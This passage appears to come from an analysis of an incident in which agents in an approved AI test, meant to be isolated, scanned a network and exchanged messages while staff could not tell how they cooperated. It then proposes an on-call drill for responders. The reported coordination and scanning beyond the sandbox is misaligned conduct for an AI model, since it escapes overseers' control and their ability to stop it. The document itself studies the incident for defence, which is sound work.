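The Foundation's concern about lost computing time also doesn't fit the incident well, because stopping a single test can't have lost much. Its advice to plan for intruders who stay a long time and for slow recovery was more useful. OpenAI restored the package service within hours on 6 July, but its staff hadn't worked out how the agents were cooperating, and the tests restarted the next day.

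A developer could test its own playbook with a drill based on the events of 27 June. On a Saturday, it could tell an on-call responder that an approved test is scanning the network and that the test's agents, which are supposed to be isolated, are exchanging messages. If the responder doesn't know whom to call, can't find the job, or thinks they need the owner's permission to stop it, the developer will have found the problem before a real incident.
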